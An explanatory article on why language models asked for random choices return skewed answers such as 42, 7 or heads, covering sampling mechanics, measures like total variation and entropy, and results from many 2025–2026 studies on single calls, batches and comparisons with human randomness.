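# Gaps between language models' stated randomness and the distribution of their answers

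## How a language model turns a request for a random choice into an answer

Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B for a random number from 1 to 100. Qwen3-8B is a large language model, a program that writes text one small piece at a time, and Alibaba lets anyone download it. In one reply printed in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, the model said it would choose among the numbers with equal probability and ended with "Here is a randomly selected value from that set: 42". In another, it said each number had a probability of 1/100, proposed to simulate the draw, and also gave 42. The model answered 42 every time when they asked for the value directly and switched off the long written reasoning it normally produces first.

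People ask chatbots for random choices to break ties or replace a coin flip (Ansari, 2026, *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*). Some researchers also use models as stand-ins for survey respondents and treat each reply as one draw from a population. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) examine this practice in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. All these uses depend on how often each answer comes up, and models tend to return a few answers, including 7 and 42, far too often. Following a single reply from the prompt to the last digit helps explain how a model can describe the options as equally likely but choose among them so unevenly.

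### From the prompt to the next token

A language model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. This vocabulary usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026). The neural network processes the whole sequence through many layers of arithmetic to produce one long list of numbers that summarises the text so far. It then compares this list with a stored list for each token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a raw score called a logit. A logit can be positive or negative and means little by itself.

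A function with the name softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and the vocabulary has $K$ tokens, the probability of token $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one. Only the differences between logits count, since adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the operator of the model picks. At a temperature of 1, a token whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. At 0.5 the same one-point lead makes it 7.4 times as probable, and at 2 only 1.6 times. Hydari and Iqbal work this through for a toy vocabulary of four tokens:

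| Token's logit | Probability at temperature 0.5 | At temperature 1 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

High temperatures flatten the probabilities and low ones sharpen them, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so at that setting most software always picks the most likely token.

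Nothing so far involves chance. With the same input, the same weights (the numbers that training has fixed in the network) and the same numerical conditions, the network computes the same probabilities again, as Hydari and Iqbal stress. Chance comes in with the sampler, a piece of ordinary code outside the network. It lays the token probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, gets a number between 0 and 1 from a random number generator, and picks the token whose stretch contains that number. If four tokens have probabilities 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, a draw of 0.45 falls in the third stretch, which runs from 0.30 to 0.60. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares the draw to a dart thrown blindly at the line: the network sets the lengths of the pieces, and the dart carries "no information about language". (Much real software adds a particular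 kind of random noise to each logit and takes the largest total, which gives exactly the same probabilities and runs faster.)

Operators often trim the list of candidate tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold p. Gu and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models at the recommended settings of temperature 0.6, k = 20 and p = 0.95.

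The token that the sampler picks then joins the text, the network processes the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the sampler picks a token that marks the end of the reply. The model therefore produced the words "Here is a randomly selected value from that set" one token at a time, before any digit. When the network scored candidates for the number, those words were part of its input and could affect the outcome only through the logits, like any other text. Writing "randomly" does not change the temperature or give the network access to the generator's next output.

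### How a network could give each number one per cent

The sampler makes the random choice, and the network sets the probability of each possible answer. A network could in principle make every answer equally likely. For example, a model might be asked for a number from 1 to 100 and have a tokeniser (the program that cuts up the text) that splits numbers into single digits. Eleven of these numbers begin with a 4 (4 itself and 40 to 49), and twelve begin with a 1, because 100 does too. To make all 100 numbers equally likely at a temperature of 1, the network would have to give 0.12 to a first digit of 1 and 0.11 to each of the other eight. After a 4, it would have to give 1/11 to each of the ten digits and 1/11 to stopping. The probability of 42 is then 0.11 × 1/11 = 0.01, provided the reply always stops after the 2. A similar calculation gives 0.01 for each of the other 99 numbers.

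A softmax can produce all of these values, and top-k at 20 and top-p at 0.95 would leave them unchanged. But if the tokeniser has one token for each number, a top-k of 20 would discard eighty of the hundred equally likely candidates before the draw. A sampler can therefore distort a fair distribution, but it is much less able to correct a skewed one because, as Jang and colleagues found, the gaps between logits are often too wide for any available temperature to even out.

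The probabilities a network assigns depend on its training. The first and longest stage produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Training adjusts the network's weights to give as much probability as possible to the token that actually came next, across an enormous body of writing. This objective does not require numbers to be equally likely. If the phrase "a random number" often precedes 42 in the training text, a model that fits the text closely will also favor 42 after that phrase; as Aboulalaâ remarks, high probability means typical, not correct. A base model is also awkward to question because it continues documents, and a plausible continuation of a request for a random number may be another request. To get a number, researchers usually write a short pattern of questions and answers for the model to continue.

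Developers then train the base model further on example conversations, on people's preferences between replies and, often, by reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored replies more probable. These stages are together called "post-training", and they produce an instruction-tuned model, the kind most people know from chatbots. The software around the model wraps each message in special markers and adds one that opens the model's turn. The network then predicts what a helpful, knowledgeable character who speaks in the first person, here called the Assistant, would write. The "I" in "I'll choose randomly" refers to the Assistant, but the network computes the probabilities behind the sentence, and separate code draws from them.

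### What "random" can refer to

In the opening example, one reply described its 42 as a random selection but gave no probabilities. The other gave each number a probability of 1/100. These probabilities form a stated distribution, meaning the probabilities that a prompt specifies or that a model writes out, in words or in numbers. The remark and the probabilities are both text, generated by the same token-by-token process as the 42.

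The answer distribution is a different kind of thing, because no reply contains it. It is the probability that a model's reply to a fixed prompt gives each possible answer, added up over all ways of writing that answer. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, write it as

$$\pi(x) = \sum_{y:\,\varphi(y)=x} P(y)$$

Here $y$ runs over every reply the model might give, $P(y)$ is the probability of that reply, and $\varphi(y)$ is the answer a reader would take from it. A bare "42", "The number is 42" and a page of reasoning that ends in 42 all count towards $\pi(42)$. Replies with no usable answer form a separate category. The sampler's settings have to stay fixed, and so does the prompt, because the network's output depends on its exact wording.

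The answer distribution is easy to confuse with the probabilities of single tokens. A high probability for the token "1" at the start of a reply could belong to the answer 1, 17 or 100. Ansari therefore computes the probability of a number by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens by the probability that the model stops there. Ansari also adds the probabilities of two spellings, with and without a space in front, because many tokenisers treat these as different tokens. Gu and colleagues give the example of "move left" and "move right", which may share their first token, in which case the probabilities for that token do not show which way a model is likely to move. Temperature acts at every token, so rescaling the probabilities of whole answers does not give the distribution at a new temperature.

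For the request in the opening example, the stated distribution gives 42 one per cent and the answer distribution gives it practically everything.

### Measuring the gap

Researchers usually express such a mismatch as a total variation distance, or TV. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same answers,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|$$

TV runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no answer in common. Suppose a model asked to flip a fair coin answers heads 85% of the time, the share that Jang and colleagues recorded for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Heads has 0.35 too much probability and tails has 0.35 too little. These differences add up to 0.70, which is halved to give a TV of 0.35 because the sum counts the same probability twice, as an excess on heads and a shortfall on tails. For the coin to be fair, 35% of the probability would have to move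 from heads to tails. If a model should choose each of a hundred numbers 1% of the time but always answers 42, its TV is 0.99, the highest value possible with a hundred equally likely targets.

Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$, measures how widely a single distribution spreads, without comparing it to a target. The base-2 logarithm gives entropy in bits. Papers that use natural logarithms report it in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and the 85% coin has about 0.61. An even choice among a hundred numbers has 6.64 bits, while a model that always answers 42 has zero. Entropy doesn't depend on which answer gets which probability, so a coin that lands tails 85% of the time also has about 0.61 bits. Higher entropy is not always better. If a prompt asks for heads 70% of the time, a fair coin has more entropy than the target but differs from it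 by a TV of 0.20.

### Why one reply is not enough

A single reply is not enough to estimate a TV or an entropy. A fair procedure gives 42 once in a hundred tries on average, as often as it gives 17 or 88, so a single 42 or 88 doesn't show whether the procedure is fair. Arabi and colleagues call a distribution "a property of many draws". Repeated answers soon provide evidence, because two fair picks from a hundred numbers are both 42 only once in ten thousand times, and ten fair picks are all 42 with a probability of one in $10^{20}$.

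The calls have to be independent, with the same prompt sent each time in a fresh conversation, because earlier answers left in the context change the model's probabilities. Asking for a hundred numbers in one reply therefore shows how the model produces sequences rather than how it makes a single choice.

The number of calls needed depends on the number of possible answers. For a coin, 200 calls are enough to detect a large bias. A fair coin would give about 100 heads, with a standard deviation of 7, so chance could not plausibly explain the 170 heads expected from an 85% coin. With a hundred possible answers, a small sample can make a fair sampler look biased. After 100 fair draws, about 37 of the numbers will not have come up, and the observed frequencies will show a TV of about 0.37 from even chances. It takes about 10,000 draws to bring that figure down to 0.04. Arabi and colleagues correct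 for this effect by subtracting the TV that a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws. Anyone who has a model's weights can avoid sampling error by computing the probabilities directly, as Ansari does. If a company offers a model only as an online service, outsiders mostly have to send the same question repeatedly and count the answers.

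## What models answer when asked many times for one random choice

According to Ansari's summary, Hopkins, Renda and Carbin found in 2023 that models did not spread their random numbers evenly and could not reproduce a distribution specified in the prompt. In 2024 the data company Gramener informally tested which numbers models gave when asked for a random number from 1 to 100. ChatGPT's most frequent answer was 47, Claude 3 Haiku's was 42 and Gemini's was 72. In an earlier test by another firm, ChatGPT's most frequent answer had been 42, so this can change between versions of the same product.

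### Favourite numbers, letters and coin sides

Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, ran a far larger test, asking six models to return only a random number between 1 and 5, 1 and 10 or 1 and 100. The test used seven languages and six temperatures from 0.1 to 2, with 100 independent calls for each combination of model, range, language and temperature, or 75,600 in all. The models mostly answered 3 for the range up to 5 and 7 for the range up to 10. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 and Microsoft's Phi-4 gave 7 in about 80% of their calls for the range up to 10. For the range up to 100, the most common answers were 37, 47 and 73, and numbers near either end were rare. People also lean towards 7 and numbers that contain it. Ansari later found the same preference for 3 and 7 in the short ranges, but 42 was the most common favourite in the long one.

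Low temperatures exaggerate the effect, so a model that always gives the same number at 0.1 may be only mildly uneven at 1. The runs at 1 and 2 are better evidence. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B kept giving the same few numbers at every temperature, even when the range went up to 100. GPT-4o-mini's answers did spread out. With a Chinese prompt and a range up to 10, it gave only one number at 0.1 but six different numbers at 2. At a temperature of 2, however, about 10 to 15% of its replies also ran on into nonsense after the number.

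Phi-4 sometimes added a note to its answer, although the prompt forbade extra text. One note contained the claim that the number was random and would be different at each request, and another the claim that an AI model can't really generate random numbers. When the prompt was in Spanish and the range went up to 5, Phi-4 gave only 3 and 4, whatever the temperature.

Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o several kinds of request, 200 times each, at a temperature of 1 and without trimming the list of candidate tokens. They then repeated three of the requests, adding an instruction that ruled out the most common answer by name ("Do not pick 42").

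| Request to GPT-4o | Favourite | Different answers seen | Favourite once the first is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number, 1–100 | 42 (78%) | 15 of 100 | 37 (52%) |
| Whole number, 1–10 | 7 (97%) | 4 of 10 | 3 (71%) |
| Letter, A–Z | G (47%) | 16 of 26 | K (16%) |
| Coin flip | heads (85%) | 2 of 2 | not tested |

They also asked for a decimal between 0 and 1. The answers averaged 0.55 and all lay between 0.27 and 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.11. Answers spread evenly from 0 to 1 would have a standard deviation of 0.29.

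GPT-4o obeyed the exclusion in all 600 calls. With 42 excluded, 37 took half of the answers, although all the numbers other than 42 had together made up only 22% before. This suggests that the preference for 42 is not an isolated quirk, perhaps left over from the many jokes about it in the training text, since removing such a quirk should leave the other 99 numbers roughly even. The answers were spread more evenly for letters. With G excluded, 22 of the remaining 25 letters appeared and none had more than 16%, so the strength of the effect depends a good deal on what the prompt asks for.

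Jang and colleagues also sent the request for a number from 1 to 100 to five newer or rival models, again 200 times each:

| Model | Favourite | Share of answers | Different numbers seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |

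A fair procedure would produce about 87 different numbers in 200 draws. GPT-5.4 came closest, though it gave the number 73 eleven times as often as it should have. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer all 200 times, but the other numbers could have had a small probability. If their combined probability were 1.5%, 200 identical answers would still happen about one time in twenty.

### Favourites as fingerprints

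*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses the biases in models' random choices to tell the models apart, which would be impossible if they all sampled fairly. Many customers reach a model through a reseller and can't directly check whether the seller has substituted a cheaper one. Bruckner sent ten requests for one-word answers, including a random number, letter, colour, animal and city and a coin flip, to 165 models through the marketplace OpenRouter. Each request was sent in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, normally 30 times at a temperature of 1, with the models' written reasoning switched off. The 326,047 answers cost $34.44.

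In half of all combinations of model, request and language, the most common answer made up at least 71% of responses. When asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max gave 42 all 30 times. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53, while GPT-4o spread its answers mainly over 42, 37 and 57. These favourites are consistent with those Jang and colleagues found for GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and an earlier Claude Sonnet. Their study used a different prompt and accessed the models differently, so the favourites are unlikely to come from the wording of one experiment.

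Bruckner split each model's answers into two halves and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to 1, between halves from the same model and between halves from different models. For a single request in a single language, the divergence was typically 0.075 for the same model and 0.489 for different models. To test whether an endpoint serves the model it claims to serve, Bruckner averaged the divergence over all forty combinations of request and language and accepted the claim if the average was below a threshold. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the test rejected 7.3% of true claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones. With only eight combinations, or about 120 calls, the error rate was 10.6%.

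Palmyra X5, which Writer markets as its own model, gave answers that differed from those of an openly available Qwen3 model by 0.141. That is about the typical distance between two halves of one model's answers over the full set of requests, which was 0.140. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation. The method is weaker at recognising families of related models. The nearest neighbour belonged to the right family in 59.5% of cases, against 18.4% by chance. Heavy further training can apparently erase the resemblance within a family, as in an Nvidia model built from Llama 3.3 whose answers were closer to Qwen's than to those of any Llama model.

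### Language, labels and position

The favourites also depend on prompt details that should not affect a random choice. Coronado-Blázquez found that Gemini 2.0, at a temperature of 2, answered 7 in every call when asked in English for a number up to 10. The same request produced 7 in 92% of calls in Hindi, 57% in French and 34% in Japanese.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found larger swings with a coin. They tested seven models that accept images as well as text on 200 random-choice tasks, with 50 calls per task, a temperature of 1 and no written reasoning. GPT 5.1 answered heads in 84% of English calls and 54% of Chinese ones, and gave the same side in 98% of Spanish ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always answered tails in English but answered heads 90% of the time in French. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite split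 evenly in Spanish and never varied in Chinese. No model stayed close to even in all four languages. Over 50 calls, a fair coin's share of heads would have a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, so GPT 5.1's 54% in Chinese is compatible with either a fair coin or a moderately biased one. The differences between languages are far too large to be due to chance.

The same study has one apparent exception, a test that asked for a random four-digit PIN. Most of the models scored above 0.87 on an index where 1 means perfectly even, and Qwen 3.6 Plus reached 0.99, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept repeating the same PIN and scored below 0.27. The high scores are weak evidence that those models choose evenly among all 10,000 PINs, because 50 answers are too few to show it. The index is the entropy of the answers divided by the highest possible entropy. If that maximum were for all 10,000 PINs, 50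 answers could score at most 0.42, so the reported scores probably use the maximum for 50 answers instead. In that case, a high score means only that few PINs came up twice. A model that drew evenly from a fixed set of 1,000 PINs would repeat itself about once in 50 calls and score almost as well. It would take many thousands of calls to show that all 10,000 are equally likely.

When Zheng and colleagues replaced the option letters A to D with shapes, Greek letters or meaningless strings, the preference moved to one of the new labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the black square every time in a card-drawing task, and in another task it chose one meaningless string in 84% of calls. When all four options were empty, most models favoured C. Some of the image tasks are harder to interpret. Shown four roses in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked a very slightly blurred one in 44 of 50 English calls and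 in all 50 Chinese calls. Zheng and colleagues attributed this to the blur, but the blurred rose was also third in the row, and a preference for third place would give the same counts.

Gu and colleagues separated the effect of a word from the effect of its position by reordering a list. Asked for an equal-chance pick from "left, right, up, down, fire", the models favoured "up". When the order was "up, down, left, right, fire", they favoured "left" and "right". The favoured words were third or fourth in both lists. So a model's preference can't always come from how often a word follows "random" in the training text, which is the usual guess at why models favour 42 and 7.

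### The server patrol

Gu and colleagues also tested a case where somebody could exploit a skewed choice. They told three Gemini models that they were security patrol agents and had to choose exactly one of four servers, A, B, C or D, to inspect. The prompt included the right strategy, which was to select each server with equal probability so that an adaptive attacker couldn't exploit the patrol. They sent this prompt to each model in 1,024 independent calls and counted how often it chose each server.

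The attacker in this set-up watches the patrol long enough to learn how often it inspects each server, then attacks the one it inspects least. An attack fails only if the patrol happens to be at that server. If $p_i$ is the share of inspections that server $i$ receives, the attacker succeeds with probability

$$1 - \min_i p_i$$

Giving each of the four servers 25% of the inspections limits the attacker to a 75% chance of success. No other split does better, because the least-inspected server can't get more than a quarter of the inspections.

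Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected A in 0.2% of calls, B in 29.7%, C in 70.0% and D in 0.1%. The total variation distance from an even choice is 0.50, and an attack on D succeeds 99.9% of the time. Always inspecting C would raise that success rate by only 0.1 percentage points, to 100%. The attacker's success rate was also 99.9% against Gemini 3.5 Flash, and it was 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash.

The attacker wouldn't need 1,024 observations either. Over twenty rounds, Gemini 3.1 Pro would leave both A and D uninspected about 94% of the time, while an even patrol would miss any particular server about 0.3% of the time. The prompt stated the correct strategy, so the failure can't come from poor strategic judgement. The experiment assumes the patrol makes each choice in a fresh conversation, and an agent that could see its earlier choices might behave differently.

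### Targets other than an even choice

*UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) contains 448 tasks with a wider range of targets than coin flips and numbers from 1 to 100. Some tasks name a distribution and its parameters. Others describe a situation, such as an inspector checking six components with known failure rates, or show a short program and ask for one possible output. Each model answered each task 100 times, in independent calls, without written reasoning in the main runs.

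A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compared the 100 answers with 10,000 draws from the correct distribution. The test measures the largest gap between the two sets in the share of values at or below any given point. A model failed a task only if a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. This is a lenient standard, and Python's random number generator passed every task. The best model, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Super 120B, passed 32.6% of the tasks. GPT-4o passed 23.9%, GPT-5.4 15.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 4.7%. Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model, passed 17.7%, so greater general ability does not reliably bring better sampling.

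The scores also depend heavily on sample size. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 97.8% of tasks when tested on two answers per task, but only 34% when tested on twenty. Twenty of the tasks ask for a random shuffle of a short list, about three items long on average, and the test checks only which item comes first. Neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor GPT-5.4 passed any of these shuffle tasks.

A low score here can come from poor sampling or from getting the distribution wrong. In many tasks the model first has to work out the correct distribution from a story or code, and a mistake at that stage would fail the test even if the sampling were perfect. The shuffles and the tasks that name their distribution are therefore better evidence of how well a model samples. Nemotron's lead also depends on the kind of task. In a group of 30 computing scenarios, such as programs racing to finish, it passed only 3.3%, while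 DeepSeek V3.2 passed 36.7%.

### Models of late 2026, with and without reasoning

The newest models show the same tendency. In *Bongard* (2026), which introduces a specialised decision-making model, eight chat models answered 18 fair-chance questions 40 times each. When the question was a coin flip, Grok 4.7, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each gave heads all 40 times. Seven of the eight models answered 7 for a ten-sided die in 95 to 100% of calls. The comparison promotes the paper's own model, but the test is easy to repeat.

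Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. In earlier tests this made little difference to their randomness, although it gives a model room to work through some procedure for choosing. Coronado-Blázquez included one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, which sometimes went through as many as forty candidate numbers before it answered, but its answers were not significantly more random than those of the other models. On the text and code tasks of UnpredictaBench, reasoning raised the pass rate by 1.0, 2.3 and 3.5 percentage points in three models and left a fourth unchanged.

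Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, told six newer models to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other letter otherwise, using nine probabilities from 1% to 99%. Each decision began in a fresh conversation. GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered with reasoning on, and three open models, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, were tested with reasoning on and off. None of the six reliably matched the stated probabilities without a tool that supplied random numbers.

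Foster also had the models play matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. In the symmetrical version, an opponent can exploit a player who favours either option, so at equilibrium both players choose each option half the time. The prompt described the payoffs and did not mention randomness. Foster used twelve versions that varied the letters and their order. In the first role, with reasoning on, each of the three commercial models chose the option listed first in 348 to 355 of 360 replies, and Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440. Over all twelve versions, the models in this role still chose each option about half the time, but only because Foster had listed each option first equally often.

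Without reasoning, the open models varied their choices more but still favored some options. Gemma 4 took the first-listed option in 78% of its immediate answers across the whole game experiment, and Nemotron chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was labeled Z than when it was labeled W. In these models, reasoning replaced a partial preference with a nearly fixed one when the payoffs gave no reason to choose either option.

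Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, found another way a plausible average can mislead. Each model acted as a member of a group and had to decide whether to participate, with a target of one third participating. The basic prompt gave this target without asking for a random choice, and included an irrelevant identifier, a random string of 32 digits and letters that encodes a very large number. With reasoning on, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash mostly behaved as if they had applied a threshold, participating when the identifier's value was in the lowest third of its range. Over many random identifiers, this gives nearly the right participation rate. But when an identifier was repeated, the models that followed this rule gave the same answer in 78 to 92% of cases, compared with about half for independent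 choices. With reasoning off, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 showed hardly any dependence on the identifier.

Ezaki and colleagues then explicitly told the models to participate at random with probability 1/3, independently of the other agents. With no identifier in the prompt, GPT-6 Sol participated in 3% of its answers and Gemini 3.8 Flash in none. With an identifier, the dependence weakened but remained. When four copies of GPT-6 Sol received the same identifier, all four made the same choice in 61% of groups, compared with the 18% expected if they had chosen independently at the same rate.

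If the prompt varies between calls, for example because it includes shuffled options, a date or a customer number, the pooled answers can come close to the target distribution even when the answer to each particular prompt is almost certain. Someone who can see the prompt could then predict the choice.

### What the counts leave open

Repeated calls measure the combined output of the network, the sampler and any software the provider has added around them. The sampler's settings alone could skew the answers, and outsiders often can't check them because, as Foster notes, the commercial providers don't disclose them all. Coronado-Blázquez found that the Gemini app had different favourites from the version of Gemini that programmers call directly, and could not determine why. In Bruckner's data, the same model typically differed by 0.227 between two providers, compared with 0.140 between two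 halves of one model's answers and 0.463 between different models.

A provider might store a reply and send it again when it receives the same prompt, in which case the calls would not be independent. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026), a test in which six systems repeatedly picked six numbers out of 49, does not rule this out for its own results. Bruckner checked for stored replies, which should arrive almost instantly, and found no such response times among 2,040 combinations where a model had given only one answer. Stored replies are therefore unlikely to explain the general pattern, although they could affect a particular service.

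With an open model, researchers control the sampler. Gu and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 2 on Qwen3 models, and separately tried a wide range of top-p and top-k limits. The answers failed the test for an even distribution at every setting. They still failed at temperatures up to 10, and the models increasingly broke the required answer format. These results suggest that the network is the main source of the skew in those models, but this is an inference from counted answers. Locating the skew directly requires reading the token probabilities before the sampler acts on them.

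The experiments rule out the equal chance that the prompts asked for, but a model's answers may still involve chance. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* notes that "a biased stochastic process is still random". For example, a coin that lands heads 85% of the time is unfair, but nobody can predict every flip.

Repeated answers don't show what a model has learned about the distribution it fails to follow. GPT-4o answered 42 in about 155 of 200 calls, and it could have done so whether it had no usable information about equal chances or could write out the correct probability of every number. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to ask the model for the distribution and compare its description with its answers.

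## Random sequences within one reply, and the comparison with people

When a model lists a hundred random digits in one reply, they tend to be much more evenly distributed than digits requested one at a time in separate conversations. A model that nearly always answers 7 when asked for one digit may write a list in which all ten digits are about equally common. Each digit in the list becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can raise the probability of digits that have been rare so far. It can't do this across separate conversations because its input doesn't include the earlier answers.

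With a fixed prompt, independent calls draw every answer from the same distribution $\pi(x)$. In batch sampling, where one reply contains all the draws, draw $i$ comes from $\pi(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$, which can change after every digit. The draws are independent only if the earlier digits don't affect this distribution. A good batch therefore needs the right frequencies and an order in which earlier draws don't help predict the next one.

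A bag of ten balls, numbered 0 to 9, shows how far apart these can be. Someone draws the balls one at a time without putting them back, and refills the bag when it is empty. After ten full rounds every digit has come up exactly ten times, so the total variation distance from even chances is 0. A hundred rolls of a fair ten-sided die would typically show a distance of about 0.12. But anyone who keeps track of the balls can guess the next digit with a probability of 1/10 at the start of a round, 1/2 when two balls are left, and 1 when only one is left. Over a whole round the guesser is right, on average, with probability

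$$\frac{1}{10}\left(\frac{1}{10}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{2}+1\right) \approx 0.29$$

which is almost three times the rate for a fair die. Counting digits would never reveal this. Looking at neighbouring digits would, because a digit can follow itself only when the bag has just been refilled.

### Batches against separate calls

*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) compared the two methods on 11 models and 15 target distributions, ranging from a coin with a 70% chance of one side to distributions with frequent extreme values. Each model wrote 1,000 draws in one reply and gave one draw in each of 1,000 independent calls, at a temperature of 1 and without trimming the list of candidate tokens. A model passed a distribution if a statistical test at the 1% level found no significant difference between its draws and the target. For continuous distributions this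 was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, as in UnpredictaBench, which allowed a gap of up to about 7 percentage points between the cumulative distributions.

| | 1,000 draws in one reply | 1,000 independent calls |
|---|---|---|
| Best model's pass rate | 40% (6 of 15) | 7% (1 of 15) |
| Median pass rate | 7% | 0% |
| Models that passed nothing | 3 of 11 | 10 of 11 |

In independent calls, the only success was one model matching the target for a coin weighted 70% to one side. Five other models each missed that target by 0.32, about the error a model would get by always giving the likelier side.

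Zhao and colleagues asked models for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, then measured how far the values would have to move, on average, to match an even spread. A model that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25. Several models scored 0.03 or less in batches, but none scored below 0.15 in independent calls.

The tests on batches measure only how often values occur, not their order, so the bag of balls would pass easily. Even the modest pass rates are therefore upper limits, and the best model's batch behaved like independent draws for at most 40% of targets.

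Zhao and colleagues varied the batch length from 50 to 2,000 draws with two models. The distance from the target fell at first, as later draws made up for earlier ones, but rose steadily beyond about 1,000 draws. They also report a slow rise for independent calls, which is harder to explain. According to their own analysis, if the answer distribution is fixed, the expected error after $N$ calls is a constant plus a term that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The error should therefore level off. Chance or a change in the provider's service could have caused the rise.

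In a more practical test, six models each wrote 1,000 image descriptions of a person in a coat, one per call, from a prompt that specified how height, ethnicity and other traits should vary. The average heights were 171 to 173 cm, close to the target of 169, but the standard deviations were between 0.9 and 5.6 cm instead of 10. GPT-4o described no Hispanic people, although the target was 20%. Because each description was written in a fresh call, nothing in the input indicated that a group was missing. In a single long reply, the model would at least have had the earlier descriptions in its input.

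### Draws that avoid the earlier ones

Gu and colleagues tested the effect of this record by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for one digit from 0 to 9 per call and telling it some or all of the digits it had given before. With the full history in the prompt, the frequencies came close to even. When the prompt gave only the most recent digit, which is not enough to work out which digits are overdue, the answers stayed heavily skewed and tended to jump between 7 and the low digits 1 and 2.

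Even with the full history, the draws were not independent. Each digit was negatively correlated with roughly the next ten, so the model tended to move away from values it had given recently. Yet in the printed examples, the model correctly wrote in its reasoning that the earlier draws were irrelevant.

One printed history of 60 draws looks much like the bag. It begins 4, 8, 2, 6, 3, 5, 9, 1, 0, 7, and the next ten draws also contain every digit exactly once. Ten fair draws are all different only about once in 2,800 tries. Over the whole history, eight digits appear six times, one appears five times and one seven times. Frequencies this even are themselves a warning sign, because fair draws would produce them only about once in 58,000 sets of 60. No digit follows itself, although a fair process would produce about six immediate repeats, and would produce none only about 0.2% of the time.

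Gu and colleagues also asked for 1,024 digits in one reply. In one reply, Gemini soon settled on a fixed order of ten digits and repeated it to the end. Another reply ended with the digits 0 to 9 repeated in order. A reader could predict nearly every digit in these stretches, even though all ten were equally common. The replies were also often the wrong length, and some contained more than 10,000 numbers. Across repeated batches, the first number was still skewed, as one would expect, because the model writes it before there are any earlier numbers to balance.

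With the full history, Gemini's draws from a normal distribution improved but still did not fit the target. Qwen3-32B's answers remained uneven, even on the digits.

Other models besides Gemini also avoid repeats. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that number sequences from instruction-tuned models most often contained no repeated values, while random sequences and those from base models most often contained three repetitions. A model's habits can identify it from a list, as they can from single answers. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One Sequence Is Enough*, asked 51 models for 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355 and trained a classifier on the replies. The classifier identified the right model from a single new reply 92.7% of the time.

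### Coin flips in a row

Coin flips allow a closer comparison with people, because psychologists have spent decades asking volunteers to make up sequences of them. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, a later version of a paper first posted in 2024, Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked six chat models from 2023 and 2024 to flip 20 coins, then compared the results with published human data. They varied the temperature from 0 to 1.5 and analysed the sequences in overlapping stretches of eight flips.

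| | Fair coin | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences that start with heads | 50% | about 80% | 81–100% at temperature 1 |
| Flips that differ from the one before | 50% | about 60% | about 70% for most models |
| Error in predicting the next flip | 0.25 | just above 0.24 | usually lower than for people |

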